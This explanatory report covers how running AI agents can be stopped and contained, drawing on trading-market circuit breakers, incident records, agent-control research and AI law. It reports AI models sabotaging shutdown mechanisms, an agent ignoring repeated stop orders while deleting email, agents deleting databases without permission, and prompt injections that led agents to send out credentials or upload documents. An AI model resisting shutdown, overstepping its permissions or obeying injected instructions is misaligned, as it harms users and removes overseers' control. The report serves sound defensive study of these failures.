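A small change in a breaker's threshold can greatly change how often it stops a healthy agent by mistake. Suppose the system refuses 2% of a healthy agent's tool calls, the refusals are independent, and the breaker checks each block of ten calls. Over 1,000 calls, a breaker that trips on at least three refusals in a block has about an 8% chance of stopping the agent, while one that trips on at least two has about an 80% chance.

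Lowering the threshold from three refusals to two adds little protection. If an agent has gone wrong and the system now refuses half its calls, the breaker's chance of tripping in the next block rises only from 95% to 99%. Real refusals tend to cluster, so a developer should test thresholds on records of ordinary work before using them.

Researchers have published few measurements of how often rate limits or circuit breakers interrupt agents by mistake. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 1.6% in 250 harmless runs, but it tested a broader kind of rule enforcement. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.6%. There is even less evidence on how much harm such limits prevent outside the laboratory.

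Someone must also decide when the agent may start again. An automatic reset makes sense if the cause is likely to pass, such as an overloaded server. If the cause is the agent's task or something in its context, the agent will probably repeat the mistake. After OpenAI resumed testing its agents in July, the agents were back on the internet within about a day. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires high-speed trading firms in Europe to disable a trading system after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A company could apply the same rule to an agent, provided the breaker trips rarely enough that the person still investigates before resetting it.

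### Five seconds in 2010

Financial markets offer the best-documented evidence on automatic limits, because trading programs outpaced people long before agents did. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, major US share indexes fell more than 5% in minutes and quickly recovered. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, attributed the crash partly to an algorithm that was selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm set its pace by recent trading volume, without regard to price or time, so it sold more as volume rose, even though prices were collapsing.

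At 2:45:28 p.m. during the flash crash, an automatic mechanism at the exchange paused trading in E-Mini contracts for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official findings, reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one event can't establish how much of the recovery it caused.

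Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, but the pause could still work because the market had other participants, many of them using fast programs. According to a study by IFM (2011), a financial education organisation, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, though no trades could go through. This gave buyers time to return. When an agent is working on a folder of files, there are no other participants to step in, so a five-second pause achieves nothing unless a monitor uses the time to check what the agent is doing.

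The pause also didn't correct the algorithm, which kept selling until 2:51, though this mattered less once prices were rising. By contrast, an agent that resumes a mistaken deletion after a five-second pause will do just as much damage as it would have without the pause.

Regulators later added longer pauses. By 2013, if a share price moved outside a band around its recent average and didn't return within 15 seconds, trading in that share stopped for five minutes. Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 could trigger market-wide halts.

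### Forty-five minutes in 2012

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because nothing automatically stopped its faulty trading system. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the incident in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth, which still had old code unused since 2003. The new software reused a setting that switched this code on. The old code originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that tracked those shares and never retested the code. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders even after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it made over four million trades, or roughly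 1,500 a second.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed huge positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, relied on people to notice a breach, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too and made things worse. Knight had no clear rule for when to disconnect a faulty system. It was losing an average of about $10 million a minute, too much to justify diagnosing the fault before stopping the system.

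The account where the unwanted shares collected had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. If these positions had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic stop at the limit would have prevented almost all of the loss.

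The US market access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already required brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits "in the aggregate". Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but it paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### What carries over to agents

An agent's limits should be connected to a mechanism that stops it automatically, which Knight's $2 million limit lacked. The limits should also count each action when the agent issues it, so that they include actions still under way. Knight's limits ignored outstanding orders, whereas the European regulation requires firms to count orders as soon as they send them.

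The people who set limits will also be tempted to loosen them. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, tells firms in its *Market Access Rule* guidance to document why they change a threshold and to reverse temporary changes afterwards. It has also found firms setting unreasonable limits and leaving some types of order out of their checks. A company that raises an agent's limit for one large job could set the increase to expire when the job ends.

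Limits are easier to set in finance than for agents because a broker can add up thousands of different trades in dollars. An agent's deletions are harder to add up, since 20 of them might be temporary files or theses. The developer could require more tokens to delete more valuable files, but somebody would have to value the files first.

Stopping halfway can also do more harm with an agent than with a trading firm. A trading firm that stops sending orders still has to deal with the shares it holds, but an agent that stops while moving customer records between databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. A cut-off for that job should take effect between records, or leave the agent enough budget to finish moving the current one.

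Brokers also have to obey their rules, while the law for agents is less settled. Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and many agents may not qualify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that lawmakers have delayed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Harm that stays under the limit

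Some agents do harm slowly enough that no rate limit will catch it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine for a month, and it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A limit on the number of sales would only have slowed the losses. A circuit breaker that tripped when the business had lost a set amount would have stopped them, however slowly they built up.

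An agent can also exceed a limit by splitting its work across accounts. If each account has its own limit, an agent that can open ten accounts gets ten times the allowance. The market access rule deals with this by setting limits for each customer and for the broker as a whole, and limits on agents could similarly cover everything an owner runs. This is much harder when an agent passes work to another company's agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) considers it an open problem to coordinate limits across agents, tools and tasks without making the agents less useful.

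The loss of speed is easier to reduce. Suppose an agent making 20 tool calls a minute has a job that takes 1,000 calls, 20 of them deletions. Without a limit, it would finish in 50 minutes. If the one-a-minute bucket applied to every call, the job would take more than 16 hours. If the bucket applied only to deletions, and they were spread evenly through the job, the agent would make one every two and a half minutes and never have to wait. But the limit would then not restrict other harmful actions, such as emailing the files to a stranger.

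## Can a running agent be stopped, and who must be able to stop it?

When an agent does harm that no limit catches, somebody has to stop it, and telling it to stop may not work. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, discovered this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and a screenshot of the exchange. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the harness condensed the model's context, and the condensed version left out the instruction to wait.

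The agent began deleting old mail in bulk. Yue messaged it from a phone at 6:00 p.m. to ask what it was doing, then told it to stop three times in the next three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, so Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and stopped it there.

Accounts of the loss differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. The OECD's AI-written summary, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, reports that it deleted hundreds. Either way, the agent continued after three orders to stop, until its program was ended.

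### Asking an agent to stop

Yue's messages could have failed in two ways. The harness may have held them back until the current job was finished, so that the model never received them. Or it may have passed them on as a few more lines in a long text, and the model continued anyway. The screenshot doesn't show which happened. In both cases the stop depended on the agent's cooperation, which an external stop doesn't need because it acts on the software and accounts that turn the model's output into actions.

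*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop* (2026) sets a strict standard for obeying a stop message. The experiment interrupts an agent after its first or second command in a harmless task, and the agent passes only if it issues no further commands. The experiment separately measures whether the agent's final message mentions the halt, since an agent can acknowledge an order and carry on. Each way of delivering the halt gets 20 trials, so even a perfect score would be consistent with an agent that ignores one halt in seven.

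Some AI models have resisted being shut down. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Most resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, where a developer would naturally put it. The experiment used older models in artificial situations. In a benchmark of more realistic scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%.

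An agent can behave this way without fearing death, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. Penalising disobedience doesn't fully solve this, because an agent that loses 1,000 points for ignoring a stop command will still ignore it for a task worth 2,000. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues prove that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward, so a designer must rank the stop command above every other objective instead of weighing it against them. Vincent Conitzer proposes an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. A weak agent can't achieve that and does useful work instead, while one strong enough to defeat its containment would shut itself down. The scheme works only if developers then refrain from building something stronger.

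Agents can also obey too readily. Perez recounts how one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. An agent that stops for anyone who asks is easy for attackers to disable. The software that enforces a stop, not the agent, therefore has to check who sent the order.

### Stopping an agent from outside

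People can cut the harness's connections, close the accounts it uses or shut the harness down, whatever the model writes. Perez identifies six places where people can apply a stop, but none of them stops everything.

| Where the stop acts | What it ends | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The connection to a tool | Use of that tool | Attempts through other tools | Company using the agent |
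| The server running the harness | The agent's loop | A copy started elsewhere | That company or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | Replies to the harness | The harness and calls already issued | Model provider |
| The processors | Computation on those chips | A harness running on other machines | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Everything on that equipment | Effects on other systems | Data centre or utility |

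Yue stopped the agent by shutting down its harness, the program that ran it. This worked because the harness was on a single computer that Yue could reach quickly. A company's agent may instead use one firm's model, another's servers and a third's email service.

Stopping the model can also affect far more people than necessary. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The public one didn't return worldwide until July 1. Cutting off one agent's account would leave other users unaffected, but responders have to know which account it is.

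Some stop controls are less reliable than they look. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tests the approval gates, cancellation commands and time limits in agent frameworks, the software packages developers use to build agents. The tests don't involve a model because they concern what the framework guarantees. Suppose an agent issues two actions at once, a payment that needs approval and an email that doesn't. The email can go out while the framework waits for a decision on the payment, so a person who clicks "reject" may wrongly believe that nothing has happened. Similar failures occurred in independently designed frameworks. When every action had to pass a gate outside the framework, the second action waited too, and neither took effect after a rejection.

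### What a stop can leave behind

Ending the loop doesn't cancel what the agent has already started. An agent may have scheduled a job for midnight or left invoices in a mail server's queue, so whoever stops it also has to clear the queues and schedules it could write to.

A stopped agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to services, may also remain valid. A script the agent wrote can keep using a key after the agent has stopped. The service that issued the key has to revoke it, since nobody can be sure of finding every copy. If revocation fails, a short expiry time limits the damage. A script making 20 calls a minute could make 100 more calls with a key that expires in five minutes, and 28,800 with one that lasts a day.

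Subagents are harder to deal with, because they can keep running after the agent that launched them has ended. The order in which people stop them matters. Suppose 256 agents are running, each launches a new one every minute, and an operator can end one agent a second. The agents would launch about four for each one the operator ended. A shutdown that reaches all of them could go like this:

1. The controlling software blocks all new launches.
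2. It revokes the credentials that the agents share.
3. It ends every agent on its list, including the subagents of subagents. The software has to keep this list itself, because a parent agent that has crashed can't supply one.
4. It cancels queued and scheduled actions.
5. It checks other services' logs for further activity from any of the agents.

Another method is to make subagents stop by default. Each subagent gets permission to run for a short period, such as one minute, and stops unless the controlling software renews that permission. The weakness is that a brief network fault would stop healthy subagents too. Perez describes proposals to build the same principle into AI processors, which would stop working without regular authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator.

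Stopping an agent halfway through a task can be dangerous. Perez compares agents with chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak it was supposed to prevent. Engineers therefore decide in advance on a safe state, in which the plant can be left without causing harm, and on the steps to reach it. Many plants move towards that state automatically if they lose power.

An agent's safe state depends on its job. For example, an agent replacing a firewall's rules may leave the network open to intruders if it stops after removing the old rules and before adding the new ones. The safe state is the old set of rules, so the software should keep those in force until the new set is complete. People can then stop the agent safely at any moment. Where a developer can't arrange this, stopping the agent must trigger a short routine that runs without the model, such as one that restores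 the old rules.

### Slowing, pausing, isolating and ending

People hesitate to stop an agent if the only way to do it destroys the agent's work. Researchers at IBM propose a graduated response that starts by limiting the rate of tool calls, then cuts off access to sensitive resources, and ends with an irreversible kill switch.

Slowing an agent is appropriate when there is only weak evidence of a problem, such as an unusual number of refunds. Pausing it keeps its context, so a person can investigate and let it resume, but a pause can disrupt other programs that may be waiting for a file the agent has locked. Isolating an agent means cutting off its network access and revoking its credentials while leaving it in the computer's memory, where investigators can examine it. Shutting the agent down prevents it from finding a way around the isolation, but can destroy evidence unless the logs are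 stored elsewhere.

The milder responses waste much less time when an alarm is false. Suppose one alarm in ten is real, ending an agent wastes four hours of work, and a pause lasts ten minutes. Out of ten alarms, the nine false ones would waste 36 hours if the agent were ended each time, but only an hour and a half if it were paused. OpenAI's 30-minute rule relies on a pause wasting little enough time to be used often.

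Responders should be able to skip milder measures when there is no time for them. A script that deletes 468 files a second leaves no time to try slowing it first. If an agent is breaking into another company's servers, responders should isolate it immediately and investigate afterwards.

### Who can reach the switch?

A stop button is useful only if somebody near it knows about it and is willing to press it. Perez describes the case of Steven McCluskey, who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and was caught by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped another rider, and it was stopped within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but reminders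 cost little. Employers could likewise show their staff how to stop an agent and have them practise.

Anyone may press an escalator's emergency stop button, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. Letting anyone stop an agent, however, would invite impostors and pranks. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider.

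One solution is to separate the power to pause an agent from the power to take more drastic action. On a railway, a passenger can raise the alarm, and drivers and controllers decide what happens next. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. A company could similarly let any employee pause an agent for a few minutes, but require a verified, responsible person to shut the agent down or let it resume. A prank would then delay work by a few minutes. For agents that control physical equipment, Perez recommends a marked manual control that works without a password, so that a child alone with an overheating smart oven could turn it off.

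If agents belong to several organisations, there may be no single person with the power to stop them all. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can stop all of them. If several organisations put agents on a shared platform under agreed rules, no single organisation controls the whole system. On the open internet, there is no central authority.

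The Conficker computer worm, which spread from 2008, gives an idea of that third situation. Security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but entirely as volunteers. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents by what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been possible. He settled disagreements between the models using his own judgement and rules he had fixed in advance. After removing cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, he had 1,213 left.

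In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. An apology, a lawsuit or a withdrawal after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies, government agencies, courts and service providers made the rest. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began posting racist messages, which was quick for an institution but long enough for an agent to take many actions.

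People were more likely to stop a system if it was more autonomous. The last two columns of the table cover incidents in which a stop would have been possible, but the legal authority to require it or the technical means to carry it out was missing.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no autonomy | 883 | 17.6% | 467 | 71 |
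| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 22.9% | 34 | 25 |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 120 | 31.7% | 5 | 30 |

In another 340 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't.

The bottom row suggests that builders of autonomous systems often haven't provided a way to stop them in time. But of the row's 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, so it provides very little evidence about agents built on language models. Perez also can't tell whether people stop autonomous systems more often because they are warier of them or because the systems are more dangerous.

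The database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevented harm would seldom be reported to it, so the 80% also isn't a failure rate for stop mechanisms.

Two language models coded the incidents, which adds uncertainty. Before Perez settled their disagreements, the models agreed in 80% of incidents about what had stopped the system, but in only 60% about whether a stop was possible. They were even less reliable in judging how autonomous a system was, and the table depends on those judgments. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly hard ones, and corrected five where both had made the same mistake.

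The finding that authority was missing four times as often as technical means depends partly on one coding rule. The rule classed deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that there was no duty to take the material down. Someone who thinks the main problem is that software can't reliably detect such content would count many of those cases as technical. The finding that nothing stopped the system in 80% of incidents is more robust, since the share was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models had coded identically throughout.

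### What the rules require

Perez also examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those provide a way to stop a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four provide for measures such as suspending a service or revoking a licence.

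Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them "to a halt in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The Act doesn't define a safe state or specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may start again. A company using a high-risk system has a separate duty to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Public authorities can order a system off the market but have no power over its stop button. The high-risk duties don't take effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

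The requirement will not apply to many agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act has no legal category for agents and regulates them according to their use. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so it must be interruptible. A coding agent usually isn't high-risk, even if it can delete a company's live database. Classifying agents by use makes sense for protecting people's rights, but it is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do before someone stops it.

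Korea's provision comes closer to an emergency power. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer or service provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown mechanism, so a company could receive a binding request to use a mechanism it was never required to build. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident with technical measures to fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension.

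The United States has no equivalent law. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on July 23, 2026. It would require developers above a certain size to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend, according to Rozen (2026), *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that by late November Lieu had become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted Congress to pass the bill before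 the new members took their seats.

The sponsors presented the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would probably not have prevented that break-in, because the government has to know whose agents to stop, and OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it. Perez adds that the bill responds to past incidents, sets no conditions for restarting a system, and doesn't cover the companies that supply the computing power. The bill's first requirement would still be useful, because a developer that has built and tested a shutdown mechanism can use it without waiting for an order.

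Companies' own policies leave a similar gap. Perez finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or halting development or release, but not for stopping a model that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard asks developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long that would take to reach every user. The requirement to state the time is worth copying, since harm can continue until the shutdown reaches everyone.

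Technical advice is more specific than the law but not binding. Scientists, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 agreed that operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, through mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. They left for future work how to retire agents safely, including how to end their subagents and revoke their credentials. IMDA has applied its own framework to OpenClaw and recommends running kill switches on a control system separate from the agent.

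### The overseer who takes the blame

Rules on human oversight usually make a person responsible for stopping the system. Critics object that this person may become what Passi and Singh call a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures that nobody in the job could have prevented. Ben Green studied 41 oversight policies and concluded that they make the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on a check that people can't perform. A company also has a reason to keep an overseer who can't effectively stop the system, since that person can take the blame.

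The AI Act could produce such cases. The provider builds the stop and writes the instructions, but the company using the system appoints the overseer, who may depend on the provider both for evidence that something is wrong and for a stop that reaches every part of the system. The provider may struggle to supply either. A firm that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system normally becomes the legal provider, while the original company may still run the model and has only a duty to cooperate.

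Passi and Singh propose appointing only overseers with the time, training and authority to act. That would help with an agent that wrongly approves a few refunds a week, but not with one that can delete a database in nine seconds, however well trained the overseer is. For harm that fast, a better answer is a stop that doesn't need a person. Some aircraft control systems already override the pilot to keep the plane within safe limits, and an agent's harness could similarly stop the agent automatically and then call someone.

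Perez would legally require the companies that control each part of the system to maintain the ability to stop it and to use that ability when ordered. This is fairer than blaming an employee with a button, and more effective, because those companies can change how the stop works. An overseer still has to judge the cases that automatic rules miss, as Yue did, and decide when an agent may start again.

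An employer can test whether an overseer is really able to stop an agent by holding an unannounced drill on a harmless one. The drill should measure how long the overseer takes to notice the problem and stop the agent, and check whether any subagents are still running or any credentials still work afterward. If the overseer needs a manager's permission to stop the agent, the manager holds that power and should be the one on call.

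## How can harm be contained when nobody intervenes in time?

If nobody will react in time, the protection has to be in place before the agent starts. A company can limit what the agent can reach, so that a mistake does less damage, and make its actions easier to undo. These measures work without anyone recognising a harmful action. They are strongest against deletion, because people can restore deleted data from a good copy. Nobody can take back a leaked file or a sent email, so the system has to prevent the agent from leaking the file, or hold the email for a check before sending it. Containment can still fail through a gap nobody noticed, and the agent needs some access to be useful.

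### Limits on reach

When a program in a sandbox tries to open a file or make a connection, the operating system checks the rules and blocks anything they don't allow. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which the agent can change files only inside the project folder and connect only to approved addresses. The restrictions also cover any script the agent starts.

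The file and network limits depend on each other. An agent that could connect anywhere could leak the private files it reads, and one that could edit any file could tamper with the sandbox. Links between folders can also lead outside the permitted area. The script that deleted 48,218 working files followed links out of its test environment to the developer's real files. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends finding where a link leads before checking whether the agent may go there.

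A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, is a stronger barrier. Anthropic's agent for office work, Claude Cowork, runs code in one that contains only the folders the user has chosen to share. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. The second setting would prevent an agent tidying the Downloads folder from deleting the thesis, but not from overwriting it.

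In Anthropic's internal use, the Claude Code sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which shows that fixed limits on an agent can replace most of the prompts that people answer without thinking. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

Network limits usually work through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on permitted connections and blocks the rest. They can stop leaks that a monitor would miss. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs. A monitor that looks for departures from the user's wishes has little evidence of a problem here, because the instruction came from the user. A proxy that blocks unknown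 addresses stops the transfer regardless of who requested it.

An agent can also leak data through a permitted address. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, which can store files for any customer. Outside researchers showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on its list. Anthropic concluded that permitting an address means permitting everything a program can do there. Its proxy now also checks that each request belongs to the user's own session.

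An agent's credentials limit what it can do in a service it connects to, and the service enforces those limits. A narrow credential might let an agent read one table of a database but not change it, and a short-lived one limits how long anyone can misuse a leaked copy. It is safest if the agent never holds the credential. For example, when Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a proxy outside the sandbox keeps the key to the user's code on GitHub. The proxy checks that the agent is changing only the branch (the version of the code) it was assigned, then adds the key and forwards the request.

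Companies also keep test systems separate from live ones, so that an agent can make mistakes on data nobody needs. This separation fails if the agent can get credentials for the live system. PocketOS had a separate test environment, but its agent found a key that worked on live data. Test and live systems therefore need different accounts and keys, and the test system should have no network route to the live one.

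### Limits on permanence

Even when agents need to change real data, snapshots can make those changes reversible. A snapshot records a system's state at one moment so that people can restore it later. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database without permission. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), the deletion could be reversed because Replit had saved checkpoints.

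Taking a snapshot before each risky command slows an agent down. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a prototype that copies a project folder before a risky command and restores the copy if the command fails. It recovered from all 20 failures in the test, but with so few trials, the true rate of failed recoveries could be as high as 14%. Installing a software package took 6.51 seconds with the prototype and 4.69 without it. Most of the extra time was spent copying 250 megabytes. At the same speed, copying 250 gigabytes would take half an hour, so large systems usually save only what has changed since the last snapshot.

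A company also has to keep some snapshots for longer than its staff might take to notice a problem. If it keeps snapshots for only 30 days and an agent has been corrupting records unnoticed for six months, every snapshot contains corrupted records.

An agent that can delete data may also be able to delete its backups. Backups should therefore be in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for, preferably on a service that blocks their deletion before a set date. A delay on deletions, such as Railway's 48 hours, also protects data if the agent can't shorten it.

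### A backup that failed

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on November 22. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026), unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treated the agent's role as disputed and repeated *Aftonbladet*'s report that hundreds of days of work were lost.

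An investigation by the broadcaster, TV4, found that a person had deleted the edit by mistake, with no AI involved, according to Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026). TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027.

The case is therefore evidence about backups rather than agents, but a backup that can't restore an edit deleted by a person can't restore one deleted by an agent either. A company finds out that a backup is broken when it tries to restore something, so it is much better to try this in a test than after a real loss. Staff should regularly restore a backup to a separate machine, open the files and time how long the restore takes. With monthly tests, a broken backup would go unnoticed for about a month at most.

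### What nobody can undo

Undoing an action can mean reversing it or compensating for it. Reversal returns a system to its earlier state, as when someone restores a deleted file. Compensation is a new action that makes up for the first one but leaves some of its effects in place. A refund compensates a customer for a mistaken charge, but the customer was still short of money for a few days and may have missed a rent payment.

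*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. If the trip falls through, the agent can release the flight at no cost and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't unsend the confirmation email. A payment is often in between, because getting the money back may depend on the recipient. After a data leak, a company can replace a password, which makes the old one useless, but it can't replace its customers' medical histories.

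Undoing changes can itself do harm. If a company restores Tuesday's database on Wednesday evening, it loses Wednesday's orders. The problem is worse when several agents share a system, because undoing one agent's work must not undo another's. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that every task carry an identifier, which each system would record with the changes made for that task. Software could then target only that task's changes, reversing them if the system keeps old versions and compensating for them if it doesn't. This is a research proposal, and it leaves open how much of a long task to undo when only one part has gone wrong.

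Sometimes an agent doesn't know whether there is anything to undo. For example, a payment service may make a payment but lose its connection before confirming it, and an agent that tries again will pay twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,880 office and technical tasks once normally and once with this kind of fault. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks without the fault, but when it occurred, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents that simply tried again repeated an action in 53.3% of runs.

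The main study used two small open-weight models, but the gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault also appeared with larger commercial ones. A standard remedy is to give each action a unique number, so that the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. In the three of 12 task types where services ignored repeats in this way, the agents always recovered and never duplicated anything. Numbering the actions made no difference on services that ignored the numbers, so the remedy depends more on the service than on the agent.

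### Preparing changes before applying them

Since some actions are impossible to undo, it helps to delay them until the whole task is ready for a check. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that works as follows:

1. The agent works on a copy of the files. It can see its own changes, but nobody else can.
2. Emails and other messages to the outside wait in an outbox.
3. When the agent has finished, software checks all the changes and messages together, including where the information in them came from.
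4. If they pass, the software applies the changes and sends the messages. If they don't, it discards both.

Checking an agent's steps together can reveal harm that no single step shows. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log, and send the summary to colleagues. Each step is ordinary, but together they leak the password.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent took the forbidden action in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of harm Cordon is meant to catch, so the perfect score doesn't predict how well it would do in ordinary work. In one task, which resembles accidents real users have had, a cleanup command deleted many files inside a folder the agent was allowed to change. A sandbox would have permitted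 this. Cordon counted the deletions waiting in the copy, found more than its limit and discarded them.

Discarding a copy is also cleaner than repairing the original. Cordon typically undid a failed step in about four milliseconds, and the task could then continue in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git left a median of 73 differences, because Git doesn't track every file, and the task could continue in none of the 15 trials. On two sets of harmless tasks, agents did as well with Cordon as without it. On the risky tasks, when every request for approval was granted, the average time including the wait for approval rose from 25.6 seconds to 31.4.

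Staging can be difficult because an agent may need a real result before it can continue. For example, it can't arrange a taxi from the airport until it knows which flight it has booked. Mohammadi and colleagues let the agent make reservations immediately and cancel them if the task fails, but hold back emails and other irreversible actions until the end. In their test, the system released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. That result depends on somebody having correctly labelled email as irreversible, and on a separate check that can tell valid emails from invalid ones.

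They also tested recovery on simulated customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. The agent finished 57% of tasks without leaving errors behind, compared with 0% to 7% for most of the alternatives. Returning to a saved checkpoint and replaying the steps did about as well, at 53%, but restoring a checkpoint can't undo actions outside the system, such as sending an email.

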